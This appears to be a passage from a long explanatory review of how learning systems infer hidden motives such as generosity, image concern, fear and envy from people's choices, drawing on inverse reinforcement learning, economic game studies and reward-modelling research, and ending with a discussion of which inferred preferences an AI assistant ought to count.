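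A version with only money terms scored 0.663. It largely failed to predict envy, guilt, gratitude and respect, and it also predicted joy poorly. The judges expected a player who split the pot and took half to be about as happy as one who stole it all. The drop from 0.854 reflects more than the loss of the social terms, because the reduced version also left out comparisons with money the player might have won.

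The model's main limit is that it describes what observers infer, which may differ from what players want. Houlihan and colleagues say they did not test whether the judges or the model were right. They also fitted the prior to human judgments, so a prejudice the judges shared would pass into the model and could improve its score. They acknowledge that much simpler models can predict choices in games of this kind. They included reputation because observers use it to interpret choices, so the results don't show how many players split for the sake of the audience.

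The model also leaves out a taste for status, since b can't be negative and so no player enjoys being ahead. The 20 emotions don't include hope or fear because those concern events that haven't happened yet.

### How well people read motives

Agreement with human judges is more reassuring if the judges are usually right. Van Baar and three colleagues (2021) tested people's accuracy in four studies with 501 participants, who predicted other players' choices in four kinds of economic game. The researchers had programmed the players, so they knew the correct answers.

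Brown University's *Study reveals how humans learn hidden motives to achieve accurate social prediction* explains why counting cooperative choices would not have been enough. A greedy player goes for the highest possible payoff, and the same motive leads them to cooperate in the stag hunt game but refuse to cooperate in the snowdrift game. Participants inferred the motive and used it to predict choices in games they had not yet seen.

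In one experiment with 150 people, participants were much better at recognising greed than caution. They predicted the greedy player's choices correctly 87% of the time. For a cautious player, who tried to avoid the worst payoff, they were right only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best-fitting account of their predictions suggested that 87% of participants considered greed as a possible motive and only 21% considered aversion to risk. A learner that imitated these participants would probably overlook fear.

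People may also overestimate how selfish others are. In *The Disparity Between the Actual and Assumed Power of Self-Interest* (1998), Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner reported that participants overestimated how much payment would increase their peers' willingness to give blood, and how closely people's social attitudes followed the interests of their own group. Chip Heath similarly found in 1999 that people expected pay and other external rewards at work to motivate others more than themselves. Judges with this bias might attribute too many splits in *Golden Balls* to reputation and too few to fairness.

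Human observers can infer social preferences from decision speed, which most learners ignore. Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024), in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, point out that a choice shows which option somebody prefers but little about how strongly. A quick decision suggests a strong preference, while a slow one suggests hesitation. Speed could help a learner estimate the size of a weight, but somebody who is very keen to look generous may split money as quickly as somebody who is very generous.

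### Weighing several motives at once

Even with no audience, the £10 choice doesn't show whether a person cares about the stranger or dislikes being ahead, because every pound given away also narrows the gap. A person who puts no value on the stranger's money but has b = 0.64 will split 80% of the time, just like someone with w = 1.28. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) warn in *Inferring Hidden Motives* that a formula without a separate term for altruism will count concern for others as a dislike of inequality.

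Their own model starts from this formula:

U = s × own payoff + w × other's payoff − α × (how far behind) − b × (how far ahead)

The model raises each amount to a power, so doubling a payoff can more than double its effect or less than double it. A temperature parameter measures how random the choices are, as 1 ÷ β does. All four weights can range from −1 to 1, so the model can represent a person who enjoys being ahead. An observer starts with a range of plausible values for each weight and revises them by Bayes' rule after every choice.

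In the task, one player chooses between two options that each give 1 to 5 points to the chooser and 1 to 5 to somebody else. Some of the 625 possible pairs of options distinguish motives that the £10 choice does not. Suppose one option gives both people 3 points, and the second gives the chooser 3 and the other person 5. At β = 1 per point, someone with w = 1.28 picks the second option 93% of the time. Someone who has b = 0.64 and minds being behind at least as much as being ahead picks it at most 22% of the time.

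Stanley and colleagues first had 83 participants predict the choices of four computer characters with fixed preferences. One character valued both payoffs equally, one cared only about its own, one wanted the other player to do badly, and one tried to lower its own payoff. This experiment used only the weights on the two players' payoffs. The table shows how well different models of the participants matched their predictions:

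| Model of how participants predicted choices | Total error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| They placed each character on continuous scales and kept updating | 5,811 |
| They sorted characters into a few types (best of more than 15,000 versions) | About 8,470 |
| They never updated their first impression | 10,684 |
| They used only the character's last choice | 12,058 |

Familiar categories did worse than random guessing. For example, a model that divided characters into good and evil had an error of 14,640, compared with 13,272 for guessing. This test was harsh on the familiar categories, because the researchers fixed their starting probabilities but fitted those of their own model to the participants. The best of the 15,000 versions also had fitted probabilities, so its error of 8,470 is the fairer comparison.

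In a second experiment, 73 students played with one another, taking turns choosing and predicting. Stanley and colleagues compared 526 formulas, and the best one had four weights and three separate powers. Most students put a positive weight on a stranger's payoff, but weighted their own about nine times as heavily. They minded being ahead more than being behind, which contradicts Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. When predicting others, the students correctly expected self-interest to dominate, but initially expected people to mind being behind more.

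Although one formula described the group best, another, which measures payoffs against a midpoint of 3, better described 37 of the 73 students. An analyst who reports how much weight someone puts on a stranger's payoff is therefore also assuming that a particular formula describes how that person sees payoffs.

Stanley and colleagues set reputation aside, reasoning that the other player is passive and can't respond within a round. But the students met the same identifiable partners repeatedly, saw one another's choices and swapped roles. A generous choice could therefore bring favours or a better opinion later, and a student who avoided being ahead may have wanted to avoid looking greedy. The weights could partly reflect these motives.

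The experimenters told players how likely they were to meet each partner again, so an analyst could check whether players were more generous when another meeting was likely. Stanley and colleagues leave the effect of these probabilities to future research. The players were students who received course credit rather than money for taking part, which may have made generosity easier.

### Sharing onions with a partner

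A group's reward function can have the same problem. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 190 Americans who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino to play a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. They used inverse reinforcement learning to infer how much each group valued helping another player.

Each participant had 60 seconds to cook as many onion soups as possible. A second cook, in the other half of the kitchen, had to walk much further for onions. The participant could help by leaving an onion on a counter between the two halves, but this took time away from their own soups. In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14.

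The researchers trained a separate reward function on each group's behaviour in that round. Its inputs included the participant's position and whether onions were in the participant's pot, on the shared counter or in the other cook's hands. An onion in the other cook's hands was worth 0.27 times as much as one in the participant's own pot in the reward function learned from Latino participants, and 0.08 times as much in the one learned from White participants.

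Oliveira and colleagues then used these values in a second game, where an AI agent can give money to a poorer one. They matched onions to money by hand. The agent with the Latino group's values donated more often, but no people played this game, so the study can't show whether the two groups would differ in the same way.

The design also can't distinguish altruism from a wish to look generous. Participants made their choices in front of another cook they thought was a person, though it was a computer program. Whenever that cook passed the shared counter empty-handed, an exclamation mark appeared as a call for help, so it seemed to be asking for an onion. The values of 0.27 and 0.08 may reflect concern for the other cook, concern about looking selfish, or reluctance to refuse a request.

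Everyone received the same pay regardless of their score, so people who shared to make a good impression lost only points in a game. If people shared partly to look good, an agent that used these values to give away someone's money in private would repeat the mistake in the £10 example. An extra round in which the other cook couldn't tell where the onions came from would help separate the motives, as the hidden gifts did in Dana and colleagues' private game.

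The difference between the groups may not be purely cultural. Women made up 78% of the White participants but only 52% of the Latino ones, and Oliveira and colleagues report that gender and political leaning influenced behaviour. Participants also shared about twice as much in the third round as in the first when the other cook had helped them in the second. The reward function has no feature for past help, so it would miss this change.

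### Risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning

None of these models treats fear as a motive, although *Golden Balls* players can distrust each other. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, a 2017 paper by Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues, proposes a method that comes closer. Standard methods assume that people judge an uncertain option by how bad its outcomes are on average. This method infers both how bad a person considers each outcome and their attitude to risk, which can range from caring only about the average to caring only about the worst case.

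One attitude within that range is to judge an option by the average of its worst outcomes. Suppose the person who avoids the bridge judges it by the worst twelfth of possible crossings. With a 0.1% chance of an accident, 12,000 crossings include 12 accidents, all among the worst 1,000 crossings, where the chance of an accident is therefore 1.2%. If an accident does 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 12, and crossing is worth 10 − 12 = −2. The learner can now explain the detours without raising the harm of an accident to 12,000.

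Majumdar and colleagues' method is mathematically closest to treating fear as a belief, rather than as a cost or a way of deciding. It uses *coherent* risk measures, which amount to averaging costs under the most pessimistic set of odds within some range. The person on the bridge acts as if the chance were 1.2%, whether or not they believe it. As with prospect theory's weights, telling them the true chance won't help if they already know it.

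At its cautious extreme, the method also becomes the minimax rule, an unusual way of deciding that many of the students in Pachur and colleagues' study seemed to follow.

A learner needs data that can separate a person's attitude to risk from how much they mind the harm. Suppose one person values the harm at 1,000 and judges by the worst twelfth of outcomes, while another values it at 12,000 and considers only the average. They make the same choices as long as the chance of an accident is below one in twelve, but differ when it is much higher. To avoid a 50% chance of an accident, the first would give up 1,000 and the second 6,000. People rarely face such odds on a bridge or a road, so a learner may need other evidence about how much they mind the injury.

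Majumdar and colleagues tried the method on ten people in a simulated driving game. It reproduced driving styles ranging from very cautious to roughly indifferent to risk, and matched the participants' driving better than a model that assumed indifference to risk. This suggests that attitudes to risk affect how people drive, but people can drive cautiously without being afraid.

Later work has changed how these models represent risk. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), Minae Kwon and colleagues gave robots a model of people based on prospect theory, which predicted participants' choices better than a model that assumed noisy rationality. In 2024, Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli proposed describing a person's attitude to risk with a utility function over total reward, and studied how far demonstrations can reveal that function. All of these models still assume that people compare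 their options before acting, so the models don't describe someone who wants to cross a bridge but turns back at the sight of the drop.

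## Separating motives by varying the situation or learning how people decide

When one choice fits several motives, analysts can collect more choices from situations where those motives lead to different behaviour. They can also stop assuming the Boltzmann rule and learn from examples how people turn wants into choices.

### The same person with different partners

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, vary the company a person keeps. They want to separate what somebody enjoys from how much they care about other people. Their formula is

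effective reward = own reward + λ ÷ (n − 1) × (sum of the others' own rewards)

where n is the size of the group and λ is the person's altruism. At λ = 0 the person is selfish. At 1 they value the others' average reward as much as their own, and at −1 they want to lower it as much as they want to raise their own.

Suppose Nina chooses the radio station in a shared office. Tom, who works there on Mondays, enjoys jazz 2 points more than news. Eva, who works there on Tuesdays, enjoys news 1 point more than jazz. On Mondays Nina plays jazz 80% of the time, so at β = 1 her own taste for jazz plus 2λ must equal 1.39. Many combinations fit:

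| Nina's own taste for jazz over news | λ | Plays jazz with Tom | Plays jazz with Eva |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0 | 0.69 | 80% | 33% |
| −0.61 | 1 | 80% | 17% |

However many Mondays the learner observes, it can't choose between these rows. A few months of Tuesdays would settle the matter.

This example gives the learner Tom's and Eva's preferences, and Nina's choice has no later consequences. Without those simplifications, observing only one group leaves more ambiguity. Even given everyone's λ, the learner can determine each person's own rewards only up to a potential, the arbitrary number for each state whose effects cancel out along the way. The next state depends partly on what the other people do, so a potential that cancels out with one set of partners usually doesn't with another, and the learner can rule it out.

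Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that the learner can determine every λ exactly, and everyone's own rewards up to a constant, if each person is in two groups whose partners behave differently enough. Adding one cook to a pair provides two groups per person, since three cooks can form three pairs and each cook appears in two of them. The proof assumes unlimited data, a known β, and people who follow the Boltzmann rule given what the others do. They concede that it is hard to check in practice whether two groups differ enough.

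### Tests with simulated cooks

They tested the idea on simulated agents. Their main method first estimates how each agent behaves in each group, then looks for rewards under which this behaviour would be close to the Boltzmann response to the other agents. The method allows for departures from the Boltzmann rule but still measures behaviour against it, and they say it is unclear whether such measures capture human irrationality.

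The first test used random games with 512 states and three players, drawn from a pool of four agents, so there were four possible groups. The learner received 200 recorded runs in total. When all of them came from one group, the error in λ was 0.352, on a scale where 1 is the expected error of a random guess. When the runs came from all four groups, the error fell to 0.024, and the error in the agents' own rewards fell by 86%.

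A second method, which assumes that everyone follows the Boltzmann rule, had an error of only 0.059 with a single group. But the simulated agents did follow that rule, so this result is little evidence that the method would work as well on people.

The second test was a version of *Overcooked* with three cooks, two of whom worked each shift. One cook wanted to deliver soup, one wanted to cook it, and one wanted to do both. All were selfish or slightly hostile, with λ between −0.25 and 0. Observing all three pairs instead of one reduced the error in λ from 0.076 to 0.008.

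Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one cook with an AI partner, whose λ they could set from −8 to 8. The partner acted on the rewards the learner had inferred for both cooks. After learning from all three pairs, it helped or hindered the remaining cook almost exactly as much as a partner that knew the true rewards. With an earlier method that had observed only one pair, a higher λ did not help the remaining cook and sometimes left them worse off, because the partner was trying harder to satisfy wants it had inferred wrongly.

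### When the partner is the reason

The method assumes that λ is the same for every partner. This doesn't hold for honour or rivalry, because people care more about some people's opinions than others' and compete with particular people.

Suppose Nina doesn't care which station is on or whether her colleagues enjoy it, but Tom is her boss and his good opinion is worth 1.39 to her. She plays jazz 80% of the time with Tom and 50% of the time with Eva. The learner solves two equations,

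taste + 2λ = 1.39 and taste − λ = 0

and finds that both numbers are 0.46. It concludes that Nina mildly likes jazz and mildly cares about everybody, although neither is true. If Tom were instead a rival whose mornings she liked to spoil, she might play jazz 20% of the time with him and 50% with Eva. The learner would then infer a dislike of jazz and a general ill will towards colleagues.

In both cases the learner fits the data perfectly. Observing Nina with a third colleague could reveal the mistake. If that colleague enjoys news 2 points more than jazz and Tom is Nina's boss, the learner predicts that she will play jazz for the colleague 39% of the time, but she does so 50% of the time. The mismatch would show that Nina treats Tom differently, but not why. She might admire him, want him to admire her, or fear losing her job.

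Villin and Dimitrakakis say they could relax the assumption. But if λ can differ for each partner, every new partner adds an unknown as well as an equation, so changing partners alone is no longer enough to identify Nina's taste. The learner also needs to see her with the same partner under different conditions, such as when Tom can't tell who chose the station.

### Comparing public and private choices

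In the £10 example, the equivalent is to record some choices with an audience and some without. In private, splitting beats keeping by 5w − 5. In public, it beats keeping by 5w − 5 plus whatever being seen is worth. The private choices therefore give w, and the difference between the two gives the value of being seen. Here are three people who all split the money 80% of the time in public:

| Splits in private | w | Value of being seen to share |
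|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.28 | £0 |
| 50% | 1.00 | £1.39 |
| 0.7% | 0 | £6.39 |

A learner given only the second person's public choices would correctly infer that they care about the stranger, but it would overestimate how much.

Rare choices make these estimates imprecise. If somebody makes 100 private choices and never splits, their true rate of splitting could still be as high as about 3%, so the learner can conclude only that w is below about 0.3 and that being seen is worth at least £4.86. A choice in which generosity costs less would give a better estimate. If the person could give the stranger £5 at a cost of £1, someone with w = 0 would do it 27% of the time, a rate that 100 choices can measure fairly well.

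The audience must also be the only thing that changes. Everyday records seldom meet this condition, because people choose their audiences. Somebody who wants credit for a donation can make it at a charity dinner, while somebody who dislikes attention can post a cheque. Comparing donations made at dinners with those sent by post would then compare different kinds of people as well as different audiences. An experimenter avoids this by deciding at random who is watched and making sure people in the private condition believe nobody will find out.

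Even a perfect comparison of behaviour with and without an audience measures only how much the audience matters. A person who shares to be admired and one who shares to avoid being scolded may both stop when the audience leaves, so honour and fear look the same. Varying the kind of audience could separate them. Strangers who can admire but not punish should still influence the person who wants admiration, and have much less effect on the one who fears a scolding.

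### Why public conduct is harder to interpret

Ali and Bénabou (2020), in *Image versus Information*, cite field studies in which people gave more to charity, voted more and donated more blood when others would learn of it. In their mathematical model, an authority that uses publicity to encourage good behaviour finds it harder to learn what people value, because people then behave well to protect their image.

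In a simplified version of the model, a council wants to know how much residents value a proposed park, and looks at how much they donate to it:

average gift = value of the park + visibility × concern for image

Visibility is 0 if gifts are secret and rises as more people learn of them. The council thinks the average concern for image is £4, but could easily be wrong by £2 (the standard deviation). Its earlier estimate of the park's value could easily be wrong by £4. When it combines the two sources of information, the best weight to put on the gifts is

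4² ÷ (4² + (visibility × 2)²)

with the remainder on its earlier estimate.

| Visibility | Expected average gift if the park is worth £10 | Typical error in the value inferred from gifts | Best weight on the gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £10 | £0 | 100% |
| 1 | £14 | £2 | 80% |
| 2 | £18 | £4 | 50% |

Publicity nearly doubles the donations, but the council should give them half as much weight when estimating the park's value, because it doesn't know exactly how much residents care about their image. If it knew that this concern was exactly £4, it could subtract £4 or £8, depending on how visible the donations were, and recover the park's value. Adding more residents doesn't help, because the uncertainty is about their average concern for image, which shifts everyone's gifts together.

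Judging one resident also becomes harder. When people differ in how much they care about their image, a large public gift may come from a generous person or a vain one. Gifts become weaker evidence of the giver's own motivation as they become more visible.

Ali and Bénabou conclude that even a benevolent authority, for whom publicity costs nothing, should leave people some privacy. They also expect norms to adapt slowly in small villages and other places with little privacy, where people can't easily see that their neighbours' views have changed. They deduce both conclusions from a model and don't test them on data.

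A learner trained on public posts or published donations is in the council's position. But the council in the model chooses a single level of visibility, and a learner may be able to separate the motives by comparing behaviour at two. Suppose some randomly chosen residents give at visibility 1 and others at visibility 2, with average gifts of £14 and £18. The £4 difference measures concern for image at visibility 1, and subtracting it from £14 leaves £10 as the value of the park, although nobody has given in secret. This works only if the effect of being seen grows in proportion to visibility.

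### What remains when nobody is watching

Privacy removes the audience but not the person's opinion of themselves. Suppose somebody cares nothing for the stranger, but feeling generous is worth £6.39 to them. They split the money 80% of the time whether or not anyone is watching. Comparing their private and public choices then gives w = 1.28 and puts no value on being seen, which again wrongly attributes their generosity to concern for the stranger. *Perception Games and Privacy* (2014) notes that models of esteem and of self-image both typically assume people want to be perceived as "high" types, so an analyst can write the two motives in much the same way. But an experimenter can't stop people from judging themselves.

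Even when the choice is private, an experimenter may be able to separate concern for the stranger from the wish to feel generous. Suppose the experimenter promises to give the stranger £5 if the person keeps the £10. The stranger then gets £5 either way, so somebody who cares only about the stranger's money and their own has no reason to split. Somebody who wants to feel generous may split anyway. Ali and Bénabou cite limited evidence, from a 2007 study by Harbaugh, Mayr and Burghart, that people get some satisfaction when a contribution comes from elsewhere, but much less than when they make it themselves. If so, a private gift usually reflects both motives.

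Other motives also still operate when a choice is private. Someone who hates being in last place knows their rank even if nobody else does. A religious person may believe God sees every choice. Someone who has shared in public for years may keep sharing in private out of habit.

The person who wants to cross the bridge but turns back at the sight of the drop does so whether or not anyone is watching. In this case the learner assumes the wrong decision rule and needs a better one.

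### Learning the rule from known rewards

Behaviour alone can't determine both a person's reward and how they decide, so a learner that doesn't assume a decision rule needs other information. One method in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), by Rohin Shah and three colleagues, gets this information from examples of behaviour by people whose rewards are already known. A neural network learns from these examples to predict what a person with a given reward will do. For a new person, the learner adjusts a trial reward until the network's prediction matches what the person did.

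*Human irrationality*, a 2021 paper by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, gave another reason to model people's mistakes correctly. It found that irrational people can reveal more about their rewards than perfectly rational ones if the learner understands their irrationality. In the £10 example, a perfectly rational person who always splits reveals only a minimum for w, while the frequency of Boltzmann errors reveals how large w is.

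*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) assumes that a person acts sensibly on what they remember, and that memories decay in a known way but at an unknown rate. In simulations, an agent had to look at an object, remember it, and walk to the matching end of a T-shaped maze. The learner needed fewer than 100 steps to infer how quickly the agent forgot. It could then choose whether to give a hint or direct advice.

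A similar learner might assume that people exaggerate danger, and then estimate by how much. But Zhu and colleagues' learner has a model of the maze and of how an agent would act at each level of memory, and predicting those actions requires the agent's goal to be known. On the bridge, the learner isn't told how much the person minds an accident, so it would have to estimate that as well as how much they exaggerate its chance.

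### Supervised Reward Inference

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) go further than Shah and colleagues by not modelling the decision rule at all. They train a network to predict the reward directly from recorded behaviour. For each training task, the network receives examples of behaviour and a separate set of states labelled with their true rewards. One part of the network condenses the behaviour into a summary of the task, and another uses that summary to predict the reward of any state.

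The network can infer a reward even from behaviour that is a poor attempt at the task. In one test, a simulated robot arm only reached towards the place where an object should go, without picking the object up. A second robot, trained on the reward the network inferred from these gestures, closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true reward. Three methods that learn by imitating the behaviour made no progress.

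The network could also learn from an arm that reached for the wrong place, as long as its errors followed a pattern. It did better with consistent errors than with heavy random noise. This is encouraging for learning from people moved by fear or honour, since these motives tend to push people in the same direction each time.

Harder tasks needed a lot of labelled data. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. In a pick-and-place task with an arm that circled the wrong spot, the second robot closed 78% of the distance after training on the full data, but 2% after training on 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each.

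Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and under some technical conditions, the predicted reward approaches the average of the true rewards behind the observed behaviour. No method can do better on average from the same behaviour, but the average may describe nobody. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of people with w = 1.28 and people with w = 0 who like to be seen sharing, all observed in public. Everybody splits 80% of the time, so the network predicts w = 0.64 for all of them. The network needs data on private choices to tell the two groups apart, as does a learner with an assumed decision rule.

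The proof also requires new behaviour to come from the same source as the training data. A network trained on people half of whom are vain would still predict 0.64 in a town where hardly anyone is vain.

### Who could label honour

Schwarzer and colleagues know the true reward because they programmed it into a simulator. An analyst who wants labelled examples of honour needs another source, because a person's wish for esteem isn't programmed by anyone.

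Experimenters often treat the payment they offer as the participant's true reward. That label would be wrong when someone gives up money for honour. If everyone in the training data is labelled as wanting only money, the network learns that people who want only money still split £10. It would then treat all sharing as a mistake, whether the person shared out of vanity or kindness.

People could label the motives behind their own choices, but those who share to look generous have reason to mislabel theirs. If observers did the labelling instead, someone would have to check their labels, as with the *Golden Balls* judges.

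An experimenter could also create the motive by paying participants according to how generous an observer thinks they are. The analyst would then know how much a good opinion was worth in money, because the experimenter had set the rate. But participants would be seeking a reputation for the sake of the money, and a network trained on their choices might not recognise the motive of somebody who answers an insult in a town he will never visit again. Participants would also bring their own wish for esteem, which the label would leave out.

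Comparing public and private choices may provide the most practical labels. Researchers could observe a few hundred people in both conditions, use the private choices to estimate each person's w, and train a network to predict it from the public ones. The network could then estimate w for people observed only in public. The labels would still count concern for self-image as generosity, and they would be estimates rather than known rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues describe learning from estimated rewards as an important open problem.

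### Giving less weight to biased ratings

Reward modelling has its own fix, which adjusts the decision rule for each rating. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) applies it to errors of judgment. In a well-known example, people read that Linda studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Most then think it more likely that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

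Standard reward modelling uses the same β for every rating. Horter and colleagues ask a language model to estimate the probability D that the annotator's chosen answer reflects a bias, then set

β = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k × (t − D)))

where t is the level of suspicion at which β falls to a half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and t = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. The reward model then learns very little from the second choice.

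It matters that D depends on which answer the annotator picked. The annotators who submitted their own poems considered the critical reply A better by 1 point but still picked the flattering reply B 80% of the time. If the developer lowered β to 0.5 for every rating of this pair, fitting the same 80% would increase B's lead in the reward model from 1.39 to 2.77. If the developer instead set β to 0.1 for picks of B and left it at 1 for picks of A, the best-fitting reward model would put A ahead by about 1.3.

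Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers, using nearly 30,000 cases covering 29 kinds of bias. They simulated the annotators by marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. Before training, a small language model from the Mistral family chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time. Training with a fixed β reduced this to 1.8%, while training with the adjusted β raised it to 67.6%. A model from the Qwen family improved from 45.8% to 60.0% with the adjusted β.

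On a second dataset with only 21 test questions, the adjusted β again did far better than a fixed one, but its advantage over the untrained model could be due to chance.

The results depend heavily on the language model that judges the ratings. For the 21 kinds of bias where it was right more than 85% of the time, adjusting β improved accuracy by more than 80 percentage points over a fixed β. For the four kinds where it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the kinds that the judge consistently got backwards, and reversed its judgements on those. Real annotators might make subtler mistakes than the simulated ones.

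### An error can be checked, a motive often can't

The method could account for a motive only if the judge could detect it. In the Linda question, anyone who understands probability can see from the answer alone that it is wrong. A wish for praise may not show in the answer. One annotator might pick the gentle reply because it flatters them, and another because they think beginners need encouragement, but both give the same rating to the same text. The judge therefore has to flag both ratings or neither. If it flags both, the reward model loses a sincere opinion about how to treat beginners.

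Developers could tell the judge more, such as who wrote the poem or whether a supervisor reads the ratings. With that information, though, they could estimate the effect of praise directly by comparing ratings of annotators' own poems with ratings of strangers' poems. Subtracting that effect recovers A's true lead of 1 point, whereas adjusting β does so only if β happens to fall by the right amount. If β were 0.2 instead of 0.1, A's lead would be about 0.35, and at 0.5 B would be ahead again. Lowering β also means treating a vain annotator as careless, although their choices may be consistent.

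Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but say they allow this only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That defence works for the Linda question, which has a correct answer, but not for someone who enjoys being praised, because enjoying praise is not a mistake.

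## Which inferred motives a machine should act on

A machine that infers a person's motives correctly still has to decide which of them to act on. Some wishes rest on a mistake, and others can be satisfied only by making somebody else worse off.

Imagine three people, each with an AI assistant that knows their motives for certain:

- Jens insulted Karl at a party, and Karl wants to humiliate him by passing round an embarrassing story. This would be worth 6 to Karl and would cost Jens 4.
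- Dina wants a better car than her neighbour's. Being ahead would be worth 5 to her, and falling behind would cost the neighbour 5.
- Omar never enters his own cellar because he is afraid of the spiders there, which are harmless. Having the cellar sealed would be worth 12 to him and would cost 5.

Omar's wish requires nothing from anyone else, but it may rest on a mistake. He is wrong if he thinks the spiders are venomous, but if he knows they are harmless and still can't bear the sight of them, he has made no factual error and his distress is real. Karl isn't mistaken about the insult. His wish is a claim against Jens, although it may also contain a value, because he wants people to treat him with respect. Dina's neighbour would also lose out if she got her wish, but wouldn't be wronged, since nobody has a right to the best car in the street.

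### Counting every preference

The simplest policy is to count all these wishes at full strength. A designer who leaves some out has to decide which ones, and so overrules people's judgment of their own lives. Under this policy the assistant helps Karl, because his gain of 6 exceeds Jens's loss of 4, and it seals Omar's cellar. Dina's pleasure and her neighbour's annoyance cancel out, so only the car's other merits matter.

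The trouble is that stronger ill will then justifies greater harm. If the story would harm Jens by 10, the assistant would refuse to spread it. But it would agree if five of Karl's friends would each gain 1 from enjoying it, because the total gain, including Karl's, would be 11.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that counting every choice equally also rewards manipulation. A company can keep people scrolling when they really wanted contact with friends, then treat the scrolling as what they wanted.

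### Leaving out envy and spite

The economist John Harsanyi proposed a narrower policy in his 1977 essay *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*. He was a utilitarian, but he excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice because he based utilitarianism on goodwill towards everyone. Goodwill towards Karl is a reason to give him what he wants, but not a reason to help him hurt Jens, who deserves the same goodwill. Harsanyi also excluded preferences that depend on factual errors, which would include Omar's if he thinks the spiders are venomous.

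Russell's formula for pride and envy shows that this exclusion can reverse a decision. With the weights used earlier, Alice's utility was 1.7A − 0.4B, where A is her own well-being and B is Bob's. Without envy and pride, it is A + 0.3B. Suppose a plan would raise Alice's well-being by 1 and Bob's by 5. Her full utility would fall by 0.3, so she would reject the plan. Her utility without envy and pride would rise by 2.5, so a machine that followed Harsanyi would go ahead against her wishes. The exclusion also lowers the weight on her own well-being from 1.7 to 1, because part of wanting to be ahead of Bob is wanting more for herself.

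Resentment can be a complaint about unfairness. A woman who learns that a colleague earns more for the same work may resent it, and a machine that discarded her resentment might also discard a good argument for equal pay. The line between antisocial and acceptable motives is also unclear for status. A runner who wants to win wants everyone else to lose, but few people would call that antisocial.

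Harsanyi's policy also makes misreading a motive more harmful. The learner in the £10 example interpreted the responder's refusal of an unfair £2 offer as spite. A machine that applied the policy to that inference would ignore the refusal, even if the responder was objecting to unfairness.

### Counting choices made in good conditions

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel judge a person's welfare by that person's choices, but let the analyst disregard some of them. Roughly, option A is better for a person than option B if they never choose B when both are available.

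A person's choices often conflict because they depend on *ancillary conditions*, such as the time of day or the order in which the options appear. An analyst can drop choices made in conditions where evidence suggests the person misunderstood the options, then check whether the remaining choices agree.

If Omar avoids the cellar only while he believes the spiders are venomous, the analyst can drop those choices, but his fear counts if he still avoids it after learning that they aren't. The assistant might also ignore Karl's request for revenge if he makes it an hour after the party. But if he calmly wants the same revenge a month later, this approach gives no reason to refuse. It is a way of judging what is good for Karl, so the assistant needs a separate rule to protect Jens.

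Edelman and colleagues object that preferences alone can't show which conditions are ancillary, so the analyst needs an outside judgment about what makes a choice authentic. In the £10 example, if the audience merely distorts the person's choice, only the private choices should count, and the person wants to keep the money. But if the person enjoys being admired, the audience is part of what they are choosing.

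Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) argue in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* that choices are an unreliable guide to welfare when the act of choosing produces guilt, pride or anxiety. Suppose somebody usually splits the £10, but only because they would feel guilty about keeping it. If a machine decided for them and they felt no guilt about its decision, they would be better off with the full £10 than with their usual split, leaving aside what the stranger gains.

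### What pride and shame are worth

Shame and pride can measurably affect welfare. In *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2022) developed a way to put a money value on public recognition. They used it in experiments on exercise and charitable behaviour, including a real-effort task run with classroom, laboratory and online samples.

Public recognition encouraged the desired behaviour in every experiment, but it left high performers significantly better off and low performers significantly worse off.

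Fries (2023), in *Replication Report*, reanalysed the data from the real-effort experiment, reproduced the results and found them robust. Because Fries did not run a new experiment, this is stronger evidence against calculation errors than against a chance result.

An invented example shows how such gains and losses could affect a decision. A gym plans to publish how often each of its ten members visits. Five regular visitors would each pay £4 to appear on the list, and five who rarely come would each pay £6 to stay off it. Publishing the list would therefore cause £30 worth of shame and £20 worth of pride.

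A machine that inferred the members' concern for image but discounted it as vanity would not count the net loss of £10, and so would be more likely to publish the list.

### Asking for the reasons behind a wish

Edelman and colleagues argue that a machine needs to represent why people want things, as well as exclude bad preferences. They propose *thick models of value*, which separate values such as love and responsibility from fads, addictions and social pressure. These models limit what can count as a value without prescribing which values people should hold, much as grammar limits what counts as a sentence without prescribing what people say.

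A thick model could apply several tests to a wish. It might admit only things that people care about for their own sake, which would exclude getting rich as a means to something else. It might require that a value look good from many standpoints, or that people can justify it to each other. It could also favour a value that corrects an omission in another.

Karl's wish for revenge would probably fail the test of justification, since Jens could reasonably object to it, but Karl's wish for respect would pass. The assistant might then help him ask for an apology. Dina's wish to be ahead looks good only from her own point of view, so it would probably fail too, although a love of well-made cars might pass. For Omar, safety would count as a value and sealing the cellar as a means to it.

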